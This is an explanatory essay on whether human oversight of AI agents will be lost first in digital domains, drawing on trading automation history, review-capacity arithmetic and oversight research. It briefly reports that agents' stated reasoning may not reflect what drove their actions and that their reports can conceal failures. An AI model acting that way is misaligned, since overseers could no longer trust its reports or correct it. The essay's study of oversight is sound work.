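# Will Human Oversight of AI Be Lost First in Purely Digital Domains?

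## What human oversight is and what losing it would mean

Human oversight of an automated system is people's ability to see what the system does, stop or correct it, and explain its actions afterwards. AI agents, which take many actions in a row on someone's behalf, make this harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce intermediate steps and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Many people expect oversight to be lost first in work done entirely in software, where nothing physical has to move. Judging whether they are right, and which sectors would lose oversight first, requires forecasting.

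Financial trading is the natural test case. Prices, orders and completed trades are all data, and over about three decades programs replaced the people who shouted orders across exchange floors. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, says professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception. The change left a long record of how fast firms adopted the programs, what went wrong (most famously the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes) and which rules followed.

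Most of those programs were simple. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) use high-frequency trading as one of their main cases and stress that even simple programs can produce unintended results when many of them react to one another. Supervision can therefore fail without any great advance in machine intelligence. Trading is an imperfect guide to other digital domains, though, because an order is a short, standard message that has to pass through a venue, which can refuse it or close the market. An agent that edits a company's code faces no such check unless somebody builds one.

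### Agents and trading programs

Researchers have not agreed on what an "agent" is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) shows that even the leading companies define the term differently. OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Here, an AI agent means an AI model with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending orders, over many steps.

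An AI agent works in a loop of planning, acting and observing, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government. The model works out a next step, the software around it (the "harness") turns that step into an action, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. The harness can also include a checkpoint that holds an action until a person approves it, so the developer partly decides how much an agent does alone. This is the main argument of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which ranks agents by what is left for the user to do, from operating the agent at the lowest level to merely observing it at the highest. The paper notes that a developer can make even a very capable agent consult its user before every action.

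*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) retells a small example in which Anthropic gave its model Claude an office vending machine to run. Anthropic told Claude to stock what employees wanted, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. Claude spotted demand for specialty drinks and found suppliers. It also sold novelty metal cubes, which no rule covered, for less than they cost. It gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and ended the month at a loss.

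People write the rules that a conventional trading program follows. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes between language-model systems that follow predefined code paths and agents that choose their own steps, and this distinction also fits trading well. ESMA defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions that sets one or more features of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, and EU rules require firms to be able to test and control it. Testing covers less of what an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences beforehand, because its makers designed it to work without step-by-step instructions.

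The line between AI agents and other automated systems is not sharp. Reid and colleagues count rule-based automation, chess engines and self-driving cars as narrower kinds of agent because they also run in a loop, and ESMA's account of algorithmic trading includes strategies that use machine learning. The evidence from trading about speed and volume applies better to AI agents than the evidence about testing does.

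### Approving, watching and reviewing

People oversee automated systems mainly by approving actions beforehand, watching with the power to intervene, or reviewing actions afterwards. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort these by whether anything would happen if the person did nothing.

When a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, the driver acts as a gate, because the car stays in its lane without confirmation. The same car may choose its own route around traffic and follow it unless the driver overrules it, which makes the driver what Baum and Laux call a switch. Oversight can also take the form of review afterwards. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes tutors who read the records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. This feedback can only improve later answers, since any wrong answer has already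 reached the student.

How long a review takes does not determine which kind of oversight it is. If a bank holds a day's payments overnight for a clerk to review, the clerk is approving them beforehand, because no payment takes effect until the clerk is done.

Each method of oversight has a known weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises, monitoring depends on vigilance that fades, and reviewing aggregate results reveals harm to individuals late. Agents can be made to ask before each step, as Feng and colleagues describe, so the same work goes too far in calling approval of every action in a long agent task impossible by construction. But such an agent moves only as fast as its user, and speed is much of the reason for having one. Users who face repeated prompts also develop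 what Mitchell and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, call approval fatigue. They keep clicking but stop paying close attention, so a count of approvals can overstate how much anyone has checked.

Baum and Laux add that people can also set limits before the system runs. Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, but someone can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are and at what distance they act. They suggest that this kind of oversight may remain workable for AI agents when people cannot watch or review actions fast enough. It is a different kind of control, however, and leaves each action unsupervised.

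### Four tests

Four questions show how much oversight people have in a sector.

1. What share of consequential actions does a person see before they take effect? A consequential action is one that moves money, changes a live system or affects someone in a way that is costly to undo. A sector fails if the share is below half.
2. Can a person react before the harm is complete? A sector fails if the harm is usually over before anyone could notice it and step in.
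3. Can someone halt the system? It may be the operator, an exchange or a regulator, but the halt has to work when needed, and it has to catch actions already on their way.
4. How long does it take to explain what happened? A sector fails if the explanation regularly comes too late to prevent a repeat, or never comes.

The cut-offs are conventions. If people had to see a larger share of actions beforehand, say nine in ten, many sectors would fail sooner.

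That share depends on review capacity, the number of actions per hour that the available reviewers can check properly. Five reviewers who need two minutes for each action can check 150 an hour. If the agents they oversee take 3,000 consequential actions an hour, the reviewers see 5 percent at most, and working somewhat faster changes little. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats this shortfall as a problem of legal responsibility. It argues that agents already act too fast and too often for the legally responsible person to manage, and that the problem becomes acute when one person is responsible for many agents.

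A sector has lost action-by-action supervision when people neither see most consequential actions beforehand nor can react in time. If they also can neither halt the system nor explain in time what it did, they have lost overall control, meaning the power to set the limits within which the system acts, to stop it and to reconstruct its behaviour. Control is weakened but not lost when people can still stop the system but cannot work out what went wrong. They may then have to choose between leaving a faulty system off and restarting it without understanding the fault.

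One kind of oversight can be lost while the other remains. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a hospital AI tool that reads scans, where a radiologist overrides a single wrong output and a clinical lead can suspend use of the tool. If the hospital stopped asking radiologists to look at each result, it would immediately lose supervision of single results, but the clinical lead could still switch the tool off.

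### Why people confuse the two losses

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" over AI and found no agreed one; some refer to control, others to oversight. They propose degrees instead, from deviations that are fairly easy to contain up to human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged early in the year that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that. "Lost oversight" can describe both that scenario and the very different case of a trading program whose orders nobody reads in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as acting "with little to no human oversight", which would make every agent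 a case of lost oversight.

Everyday experience also makes the two easy to confuse. Someone who approves an agent's commands at a desk can usually close the program as well, so one person holds both powers, and both lapse when that person is away. In a bank or a hospital, different people hold the power to approve an agent's actions and the power to shut it down.

The confusion can also make oversight look stronger than it is. ESMA reports that some trading firms may argue that they do not trade algorithmically because a trader authorises the orders before they go out. ESMA does not accept this, since a program has still determined the features of the order. The orders do need the trader's approval, but the trader may check very little before giving it. Mitchell and colleagues write that having an overseer present does not guarantee reliable oversight.

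In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that people hold control at several levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is in question. For example, a trading firm can lose control of its own program while the exchange keeps control of the market.

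But that separation may not last on its own. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skill and awareness they would need to step in. A clinical lead who has not read a scan in years still has the authority to suspend the tool, but may be slow to notice when that is necessary. In this way, losing supervision of single actions can weaken overall control even if the system never resists anyone.

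### Where the digital domain ends

A purely digital domain is work whose inputs, actions and immediate effects all lie in software. Trading, coding and ad sales are examples. The definition covers only immediate effects because nearly all digital work eventually affects the physical world.

Commodity futures are a borderline case of a purely digital domain. A crude oil future is a contract to buy or sell a set quantity of oil at an agreed price in a given month. A program can trade it on price data alone, and a trader who closes the position in time never handles any oil. But if the contract ends in physical delivery, a buyer who still holds it at expiry needs somewhere to store the oil. The trading is digital, but pipeline and storage capacity constrain it more as delivery approaches.

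Driverless taxis with remote helpers are a physical domain close to the boundary with purely digital ones. Waymo (2026), the largest US operator, reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person to 43 cars. These agents deal with the cars only through a network connection, so their job is close to purely digital, but its effects are on the road. They advise the cars rather than approve their driving. They do not steer, and only a response team based in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

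How well remote workers' advice works as a safeguard is disputed. Every company that answered a US senator's inquiry claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The office also found that connection delay, which affects whether a remote worker could react in time, varied between companies.

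The boundary between digital and physical work is a matter of degree, and it shifts with the task. Oil trading can involve both choosing a contract price, which is digital, and storing the oil, which is physical. Similarly, a remote worker's digital message can lead a car to make a physical turn.

### What "first" would mean

A forecast that digital work will lose human oversight first is of little use unless people can later check whether it was right. Checking it requires a list of digital and physical sectors, drawn up in advance, and a rule for dating each sector's loss of oversight to find which came first. One workable rule is that a sector has lost oversight when, for a year, people neither see most of its consequential actions beforehand nor can stop them in time. This must be true across most of the sector's activity, not just at one company.

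The rule should compare shares of actions rather than totals. Software takes so many more actions than machinery that, under a raw count, digital work would count as losing oversight first regardless of what its supervisors did.

The forecast also has to define which systems count as AI agents. Fixed programs took over trading long before AI agents existed, so including them would already settle the question in favor of digital domains. But if self-driving systems count as agents, as Reid and colleagues treat them, a physical sector may be ahead of digital ones in losing human oversight.

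With those choices made, forecasters can put a probability on each sector crossing by a given date. The Brier score for each forecast is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the sector crossed in time and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the sector crosses in time and 0.49 if it does not. Getting the data is harder than calculating the score. Exchanges keep records of orders, but a company that runs coding agents has little reason to publish how many of the agents' actions a person read beforehand, so forecasters should also specify what evidence will settle each forecast.

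## Theoretical arguments for and against digital work escaping supervision first

The expectation that digital work will lose human oversight first rests on five features of software: it acts fast, costs little to copy, needs no machinery, gets quick feedback and is often used where speed gives a competitive advantage. Trading has all five, but much other digital work has only some, so each argument needs to be tested separately.

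### Speed

People cannot stop something before they have had time to notice it. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) found 18,520 sudden moves in stock prices from 2006 to 2011 that each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. In each move, the price ticked at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people take at least a second to notice a signal and react.

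The pattern of the moves also changed at around human reaction time. Moves lasting more than a second fitted a power law, in which frequency falls off in a regular way with size. The fit broke down once the researchers included shorter moves. They interpret this as a shift from a market of people and programs to one of programs alone, and they built a model to explain it. In the model, N traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies, where m is the number of recent price moves each trader looks at. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and traders outnumber strategies. Many traders then make the same trade by coincidence, and typical price swings grow roughly in proportion to N instead of its square root. With 100 times as many traders, the swings would be about 100 times as large instead of ten times.

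Johnson and colleagues leave room for other explanations, and their data did not identify who made the trades. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared similar events in US stocks across different years and found that liquidity, meaning how much people can trade without moving the price, played a dominant role, so speed may not be the main cause. But they also write that fast trading makes it extremely difficult to intervene, which matters for supervision whatever causes the events.

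The cost of a slow reaction depends on how quickly the damage builds up:

loss = loss per minute × minutes needed to notice and stop

According to meelod's *Useful Is Not Governable*, Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012 cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. At that rate, each minute of delay costs about $10 million. An agent that overpays suppliers by $20 a minute would lose $900 in the same time. A company can reduce its exposure by reacting faster or by capping how much an agent can spend per minute. Multiplying the loss per minute by the delay doesn't work when the harm happens all at once. If an agent deletes a customer database in one second, noticing a minute later is too late to reduce the loss.

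Some physical systems are also too fast for people to supervise action by action. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injector pumps, which engineers control by setting strict limits beforehand. This works because the engineers can describe the pump and every situation it will face. An AI agent's surroundings are much harder to describe, and Manheim and Homewood argue that such limits become impossible to design if the context changes or the agent's scope of action is open-ended. Speed explains why people stop approving single actions, but the danger of stopping depends on whether anyone can set good limits in advance.

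### Copying and the limits of review

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company that wants more robots has to buy them, and that each robot can be in only one place at a time. A company that wants more software agents can start new copies in minutes if it can pay for the computing, but it cannot copy its reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with settings such as patent examination and court filings, argues that hiring raises review capacity linearly at best, while the review load can grow at a compound rate.

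Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs twenty AI agents that each take 30 consequential actions an hour, and that one reviewer needs a minute to check an action. The reviewer can check 60 of the 600 actions taken each hour, or 10 percent. If the reviewer picks actions at random and each check has a 70 percent chance of catching an error, the reviewer catches about 7 percent of all errors. Ten reviewers could check every action but would still miss about 30 percent of errors. If the company then doubled its agents and hired ten more reviewers every year, the reviewers could still check every action after one year, but only half after three years and less than a fifth after five.

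Approval before each action also makes agents wait. For a single reviewer, if requests arrive at random and checks vary in length, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

mean wait = utilisation ÷ spare capacity

Utilisation is the share of time the reviewer is busy. Spare capacity is the number of checks the reviewer can do per minute minus the number of requests that arrive per minute. A reviewer who can do 60 checks an hour and receives 30 requests is busy half the time and has a spare capacity of 0.5 checks a minute, so the average wait is one minute. With 54 requests an hour, utilisation is 0.9 and spare capacity is 0.1, so the wait is nine minutes. With 57 requests, the wait is 19 minutes, and at 60 or more the queue grows without limit.

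An agent waiting for an answer may not send new requests, so the queue stops growing and the agents sit idle. The twenty agents could then take only 60 actions an hour between them, or three each instead of 30. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slowing the agents, pausing less important ones or adding reviewers. Without such measures, the 70 percent in the illustration would probably not hold as the queue grew, since frequent or rushed requests can make reviews worse, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes.

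A large fleet of delivery robots could overwhelm its supervisors in the same way. But a company needs time to buy and install robots, and it can use that time to hire and train more supervisors. It has less time to do this when digital work expands.

### Feedback and competition

People tend to stop checking a system that keeps getting things right, and software can build up a good record quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

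The twenty agents in the illustration would take 3,000 actions in five hours. If none of these went seriously wrong, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that the rate of serious errors was below about one in 1,000. A manager might well stop checking at that point. But at a rate of one in 1,000, the twenty agents working around the clock would make about 14 serious errors a day. The statistician's bound assumes that later work resembles the first five hours.

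Feedback is quick only where someone can quickly tell whether an action was right. Software tests can pass or fail within minutes, but a company may take months to learn that an agent has been rejecting good job applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so each sector, and sometimes each organisation, needs its own trial and error.

Competition can push people out even when they do not trust the system. Johnson and colleagues describe a new transatlantic cable meant to save traders 5 milliseconds. A trader who took one second to approve an order would lose 200 times what the cable saved. Tomašev and colleagues think something similar, which they call high-frequency negotiation, could happen when personal AI assistants negotiate for people, for example over holiday bookings, because each user would want an assistant that bargains faster.

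Delay causes losses this large only where being first matters a great deal. A company that updates its website nine minutes late usually loses almost nothing. Firms can also separate the fast part of a job from the part that needs judgement. Large AI models are too slow for the fastest trades, but a firm can use one to choose the settings for a simple, fast program. People then have time to approve the settings, though nobody checks individual orders before they go out.

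### The Flash Crash as a precedent

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the 2010 Flash Crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken a system until some event triggers a catastrophe. The market collapsed in minutes, but the move to high-frequency trading had taken years. Chin concludes that the danger does not require a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

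*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) describes the crash as a cascade in which participants behaved correctly given their inputs but together amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. A supervisor who checked every order separately might have approved them all. Checking every action individually can miss the danger wherever many agents react to one another.

The crash is a weaker precedent for losing overall control. More recent studies cited in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) found that high-frequency algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Chin acknowledges that it killed no one and took away no human autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as an example of successful regulation, since it led to new curbs such as circuit breakers.

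### Why digital work may be easier to supervise

Software is also easier to supervise in some ways. It can record everything it does at little cost, and people can test it in isolation, reverse many of its actions and stop every copy from one place. A company with a thousand identical agents can in principle cancel all of their passwords at once. If someone finds a fault in one agent, a single correction can fix them all, whereas a thousand truck drivers would each have to learn the correction.

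Reversibility is especially useful because actions that are easy to undo are not consequential and need no check beforehand. If the company in the illustration kept backups and delayed payments to make 570 of the 600 hourly actions easy to undo, its one reviewer would have only 30 an hour to check, and the average wait would be one minute. This could work well for documents or for code that has not reached customers, but it does not work for a leaked secret or a trade that other traders have already reacted to. In cryptocurrency, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* finds few outside controls, because nobody can change the contracts afterwards and the key that signs a transaction is the last safeguard.

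Testing has similar limits. Advisor Perspectives (2026) points out that AI agents, unlike people, can take part in limitless market simulations, and that the Bank for International Settlements has started such a project with European central banks. Simulations can reveal how agents behave together, which checks on single actions cannot, but they cover only the conditions their designers include. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

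Manheim and Homewood note that an audit of logs works only if the auditors can tell what happened. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions and that its reports can conceal failures.

Stopping digital work is usually easier than stopping physical work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a classic paper on industrial plants and aircraft, recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Shutdown is harder for something like an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilise. A company can often pause its coding agents for an hour and lose only an hour's work, but meelod warns that the company still has to know where each agent is running, which passwords it holds and what to do about actions already under way.

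Most of these advantages help people keep overall control of AI, but they don't preserve supervision of each action. Records and off-switches work just as well when nobody has reviewed the actions beforehand. They may even speed up the loss of supervision, because a company that can easily stop and repair its agents has less reason to approve each step.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of this to safety and expect slow adoption to continue. This is good evidence against treating all digital work alike, but high stakes did not keep algorithms out of trading. A trading firm that automates badly loses its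 own money and finds out quickly, whereas an agency that wrongly accuses a family may never learn of its mistake.

### Whether machines can do the checking

Review capacity is a hard limit only if people do all the reviewing. Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated overseers watch agents in real time and flag suspicious behaviour. Other automated systems would place temporary holds on accounts or transactions while gathering evidence, and human experts would receive only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and leave irreversible ones to people.

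An automated checker could help a reviewer catch many more errors. Suppose it examines the 600 hourly actions and sends the reviewer the 30 most suspicious, which contain 80 percent of the errors. If the reviewer still catches 70 percent of the errors among those 30, that is 56 percent of all errors instead of 7 percent. But if the checker uses the same model as the agents, it may miss the same kinds of errors they do. Unless people also check a random sample of the other 570 actions, the company may not discover this until the errors do damage.

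Whether automated checking of an agent counts as human oversight depends partly on what the system includes. Manheim and Homewood discuss an automated production line with a human quality inspector. Managers can describe it as a machine with a separate overseer or as one system that includes the inspector, and their choice can affect how they run it. An agent and its automated checker likewise form a larger automated system, so human oversight depends on what people can do about the two together.

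Action-by-action supervision requires a person, so the 570 actions no longer have it, however good the checker is. People can keep overall control if they set the checker's rules, can halt both systems and can reconstruct what both did. Their control becomes doubtful if they learn of problems only through the checker's own reports.

In settings such as patent examination and court filings, a human reviewer or an organisation is accountable for the errors that come to light, even if a machine approved the work. This accountability weakens an objection that *Flow-by-Flow* lists among the standard ones to limiting the flow of work into human review, which is that such limits are unnecessary if machines make fewer mistakes than people. The objection would be persuasive if accuracy were the only aim.

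### The task left to people

Automated checking also makes the reviewer's job harder, because the cases that reach a person are mostly strange and difficult. Bainbridge described this problem more than four decades ago. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who then have to handle emergencies using skills they rarely practise.

They also lack an up-to-date picture of what is going on. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do that. Constant monitoring would not solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Alarms can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice if an alarm fails. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating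 for it until it is too large to correct.

Even an alert expert could not check a fast computer's decisions in real time. Bainbridge argues that if designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail. In *Monsters in the deep*, a 2024 Bank of England speech, Hall describes a similar difficulty in trading. A tiny change in prices might switch a model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and a person would struggle to tell whether the model had made an error or had found real information that people could not see.

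Bainbridge's examples come from physical systems, so the paper does not show that digital work will lose supervision first. However, the problem is worse where failures are fast, because an operator who has seconds rather than several minutes cannot work out what is happening before shutting a process down.

To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggests that they run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or train on simulators. She adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the actions awaiting approval to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent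 asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They also warn of a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on the approvals of tired users, which would reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Bainbridge saw no useful role for the operator in failures that unfold within seconds, and called for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

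## How fast electronic and algorithmic trading replaced human traders

Trading was automated in two stages. Exchanges first replaced the trading floor with screens, where people still decided on each order but typed it instead of shouting it. Programs then replaced many of the people at the screens, and nobody decided on the individual orders those programs placed. The second stage depended on the first because a program cannot trade in a pit. Both stages happened at an uneven pace, and a few markets had barely begun the first by 2018.

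### From the floor to the screen

In open outcry, a customer's order goes through a broker to a trader on the exchange floor, who shouts a price and makes hand signals until another trader accepts. Clerks then pass the details back to the office. On an electronic exchange, a trader types a price and quantity, and the exchange's computer matches the order with the best one on the other side. Hulse (1998), in *The end of Liffe as we know it*, said floor trading cost three or four times as much as screen trading, partly because it needed so many clerks. A person decides on every order in both systems, so moving to screens does not by itself reduce supervision of each action.

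The best-known contest between open-outcry and electronic trading was over futures on ten-year German government bonds, known as Bund futures. LIFFE, London's open-outcry futures exchange, began trading them in 1988, and they soon became its largest contract. In 1990 a group of German banks founded an electronic rival, the DTB, which later became Eurex. *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) traces the competition that followed.

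The German exchange had 24 percent of Bund trading by 1993, mostly from German banks. Over the next three or four years it gained only about 11 percentage points, and LIFFE still held about 65 percent at the start of 1997. The German exchange gave traders in London access to its screens in March 1996, and a year later the US futures regulator allowed it to install terminals in the United States. By October 1997, ten American firms accounted for 18 percent of the exchange's Bund volume.

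According to Hulse, LIFFE's board announced in July 1997 that open outcry was "the fairest and most efficient" system and would remain the main one for the foreseeable future. Eight months later, the exchange said it would build an electronic system to run alongside open outcry. By then Eurex already had most of the market. LIFFE's members approved the change in June 1998 with 98 percent in favour, but on a typical day in July LIFFE traded 8,000 Bund contracts while Eurex traded 238,000. In October, Eurex's share passed 99.9 percent.

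The German exchange took about seven years to win the first third of the market and 21 months to win the rest. Anyone extrapolating the mid-1990s trend would have expected the London floor to last for decades.

### Why the Bund market moved

A trader choosing between the two exchanges had to compare total costs:

cost per contract = liquidity cost + exchange fee + broker's charge

Liquidity cost has two parts. Buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive, and a large order pushes the price against whoever placed it. To measure the second part, Pirrong used a model in which

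m(t) = m(t−1) + λV(t) + news

Here m is the logarithm of the contract's true value, V is the number of contracts bought in a trade (negative if sold), and λ is how far each contract moves the price. A low λ means people can trade large amounts cheaply.

In mid-1997, λ was considerably lower in London. The two exchanges were about level by November, and Frankfurt had a clear lead by March 1998. The gap between buying and selling prices hardly changed on either exchange until LIFFE had lost more than 80 percent of the market, so better prices on the screens cannot explain why traders began to leave.

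Pirrong concludes that Eurex, an electronic exchange, took business from LIFFE's trading floor because its fees and running costs were lower. In 1997 Eurex charged about $0.33 a contract and LIFFE $0.66. Price Waterhouse estimated that executing a contract on a floor cost about three times as much as on an electronic exchange, and brokers had to recover that cost from customers. In January 1998 Eurex capped each trader's fees at 4,500 marks a year, so traders who reached the cap paid no exchange fee on further trades. Its market share rose 17 percentage points that month. LIFFE did not cut its fees until the end of March.

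Once volume began to leave LIFFE, the loss drove more volume away. Pirrong found that λ changed little when daily volume fell from 200,000 contracts to 120,000, but rose steeply when it fell from 120,000 to 40,000. In October 1997, a 100-contract trade was about $4 per contract cheaper in London. In March 1998, a 200-contract trade was about $6 per contract cheaper in Frankfurt for traders who had reached the fee cap. These amounts are probably too large, as Pirrong acknowledges, because LIFFE did not record trade sizes reliably and he had to infer them, but the reversal itself is more certain.

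Pirrong doubts that Eurex would have grown large enough for its low fees to matter without early business from the German banks that owned it. A new exchange with little volume has a high λ, which keeps traders away however low the fees are. The banks solved this problem by sending Eurex their own orders, and in 1997 German members still accounted for about 81 percent of its volume.

The floor may also have had an advantage when prices were volatile. In *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, a Bank of England study, Breedon and Holland (1998) found that the two Bund markets cost about the same to trade on, but that business tended to move towards the floor at volatile times. One possible reason, according to Pirrong, is that someone with private information can hide more easily behind an anonymous screen than in a pit, which makes other traders more cautious. Traders may have preferred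 dealing face to face on the most difficult days, but a floor also has to cover its costs the rest of the time.

The Bund case is extreme. Jones (2015) wrote in *Battle Of The Bund II At A Cinema Near You Soon* that exchanges had seen nothing similar in the 17 years since. Eurex tried to repeat its success against the Chicago Board of Trade, which cut its fees just before Eurex arrived and kept nearly all of its business. But that contest was mainly about which exchange would win, as screens were already replacing the floor in Chicago without pressure from a foreign rival.

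### New York and Chicago

The New York Stock Exchange lost its dominance almost as fast as LIFFE did, after a rule change. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that the exchange's share of trading in its listed stocks fell from 79.1 percent in January 2005 to 25.1 percent in October 2009.

Before Regulation NMS, if the New York Stock Exchange floor displayed the best price for a stock, other venues generally could not trade at a worse one, even though a person on the floor might take many seconds to respond. The SEC adopted the regulation in 2005, and it ended this protection for manual quotes. The exchange opened its displayed prices to fully automated trading in October 2006. Its average time to complete a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009.

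The fall in market share overstates how much business left the floor for machines elsewhere, since New York was automating its own trading at the same time. It also understates the change, because total trading in these stocks nearly tripled. The time per order is more informative about supervision than market share is, because a person can read an order in ten seconds but hardly in less than one.

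Chicago's exchanges took longer to move their customers from the pits to screens. According to PBS, open outcry trading in the pits made up most of the Chicago Board of Trade's volume until 2003. By February 2015, it had fallen to 1 percent of futures volume at CME Group, which by then owned the Board of Trade, and CME announced that it would close most of its futures pits that July (CME Group, 2015).

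Options trading stayed in the pits longer. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell at a set price, and traders often combine several options in one deal, which is harder to express as a standard order. Floor traders had hoped this complexity would protect their jobs, and it did for a few years. The pits' share of Chicago corn options was still 87 percent in 2010, but *The Futures Past* (Hartman and Weber, 2015) put it at 40 percent five years later. The shift was further along for oil options in New York, where Fortune (2016) counted more than 200,000 crude oil options traded on screens and just over 3,000 on the floor on one day in April 2016.

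### From people at screens to programs

Programs took over the work of screen traders in stages. The simplest programs carry out decisions that people have already made. For example, an investor who wants to buy 100,000 shares gives the order to a broker's program, which splits it into hundreds of small orders and chooses when and where to send each one, without anyone approving them individually.

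Other programs took over market making, which means offering to buy and sell throughout the day and earning the difference between the two prices. Specialists did this work on the old trading floors in return for certain privileges, and they had duties to the market. The SEC found that by 2010, trading firms with fast programs and no such duties had largely replaced them. A market-making program could cancel 90 percent or more of its orders, often within a second of sending them. Programs with a directional strategy bet on where the price will move next.

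Electronic and algorithmic trading greatly increased the number of trades. In New York-listed stocks, the average trade shrank from 724 shares in 2005 to 268 in 2009, while the number of daily trades rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million. Over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, that is more than 900 trades a second, not counting cancelled orders.

It is uncertain how much of this trading was high-frequency. The SEC wrote in 2010 that estimates varied widely but were typically half of US share volume or more, so "about half by 2009" is a reasonable summary for US shares. Estimating the share was difficult partly because "high-frequency trading" had no settled definition. The term could cover an independent firm, a desk inside a bank or a hedge fund, and the same firm might run one strategy that traded thousands of times a day and another that traded rarely. Estimates from different years are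 hard to compare because a rise or fall may only reflect a different definition.

### Which futures automated first

Data on US futures are more precise because the exchange's records identify which orders came from an automated system. In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (2019), Haynes and Roberts, two economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, compared two two-year periods, each running from November to October. The table gives the share of trading volume that came from automated systems, counting both sides of every trade.

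| Futures on | 2014–16 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Share indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy (all) | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Agriculture (all) | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Livestock | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Lumber and pulp | 20.4% | 25.5% |
| Dairy | 14.6% | 22.9% |
| Biofuels | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Coal | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Electricity | 0.0% | 0.0% |

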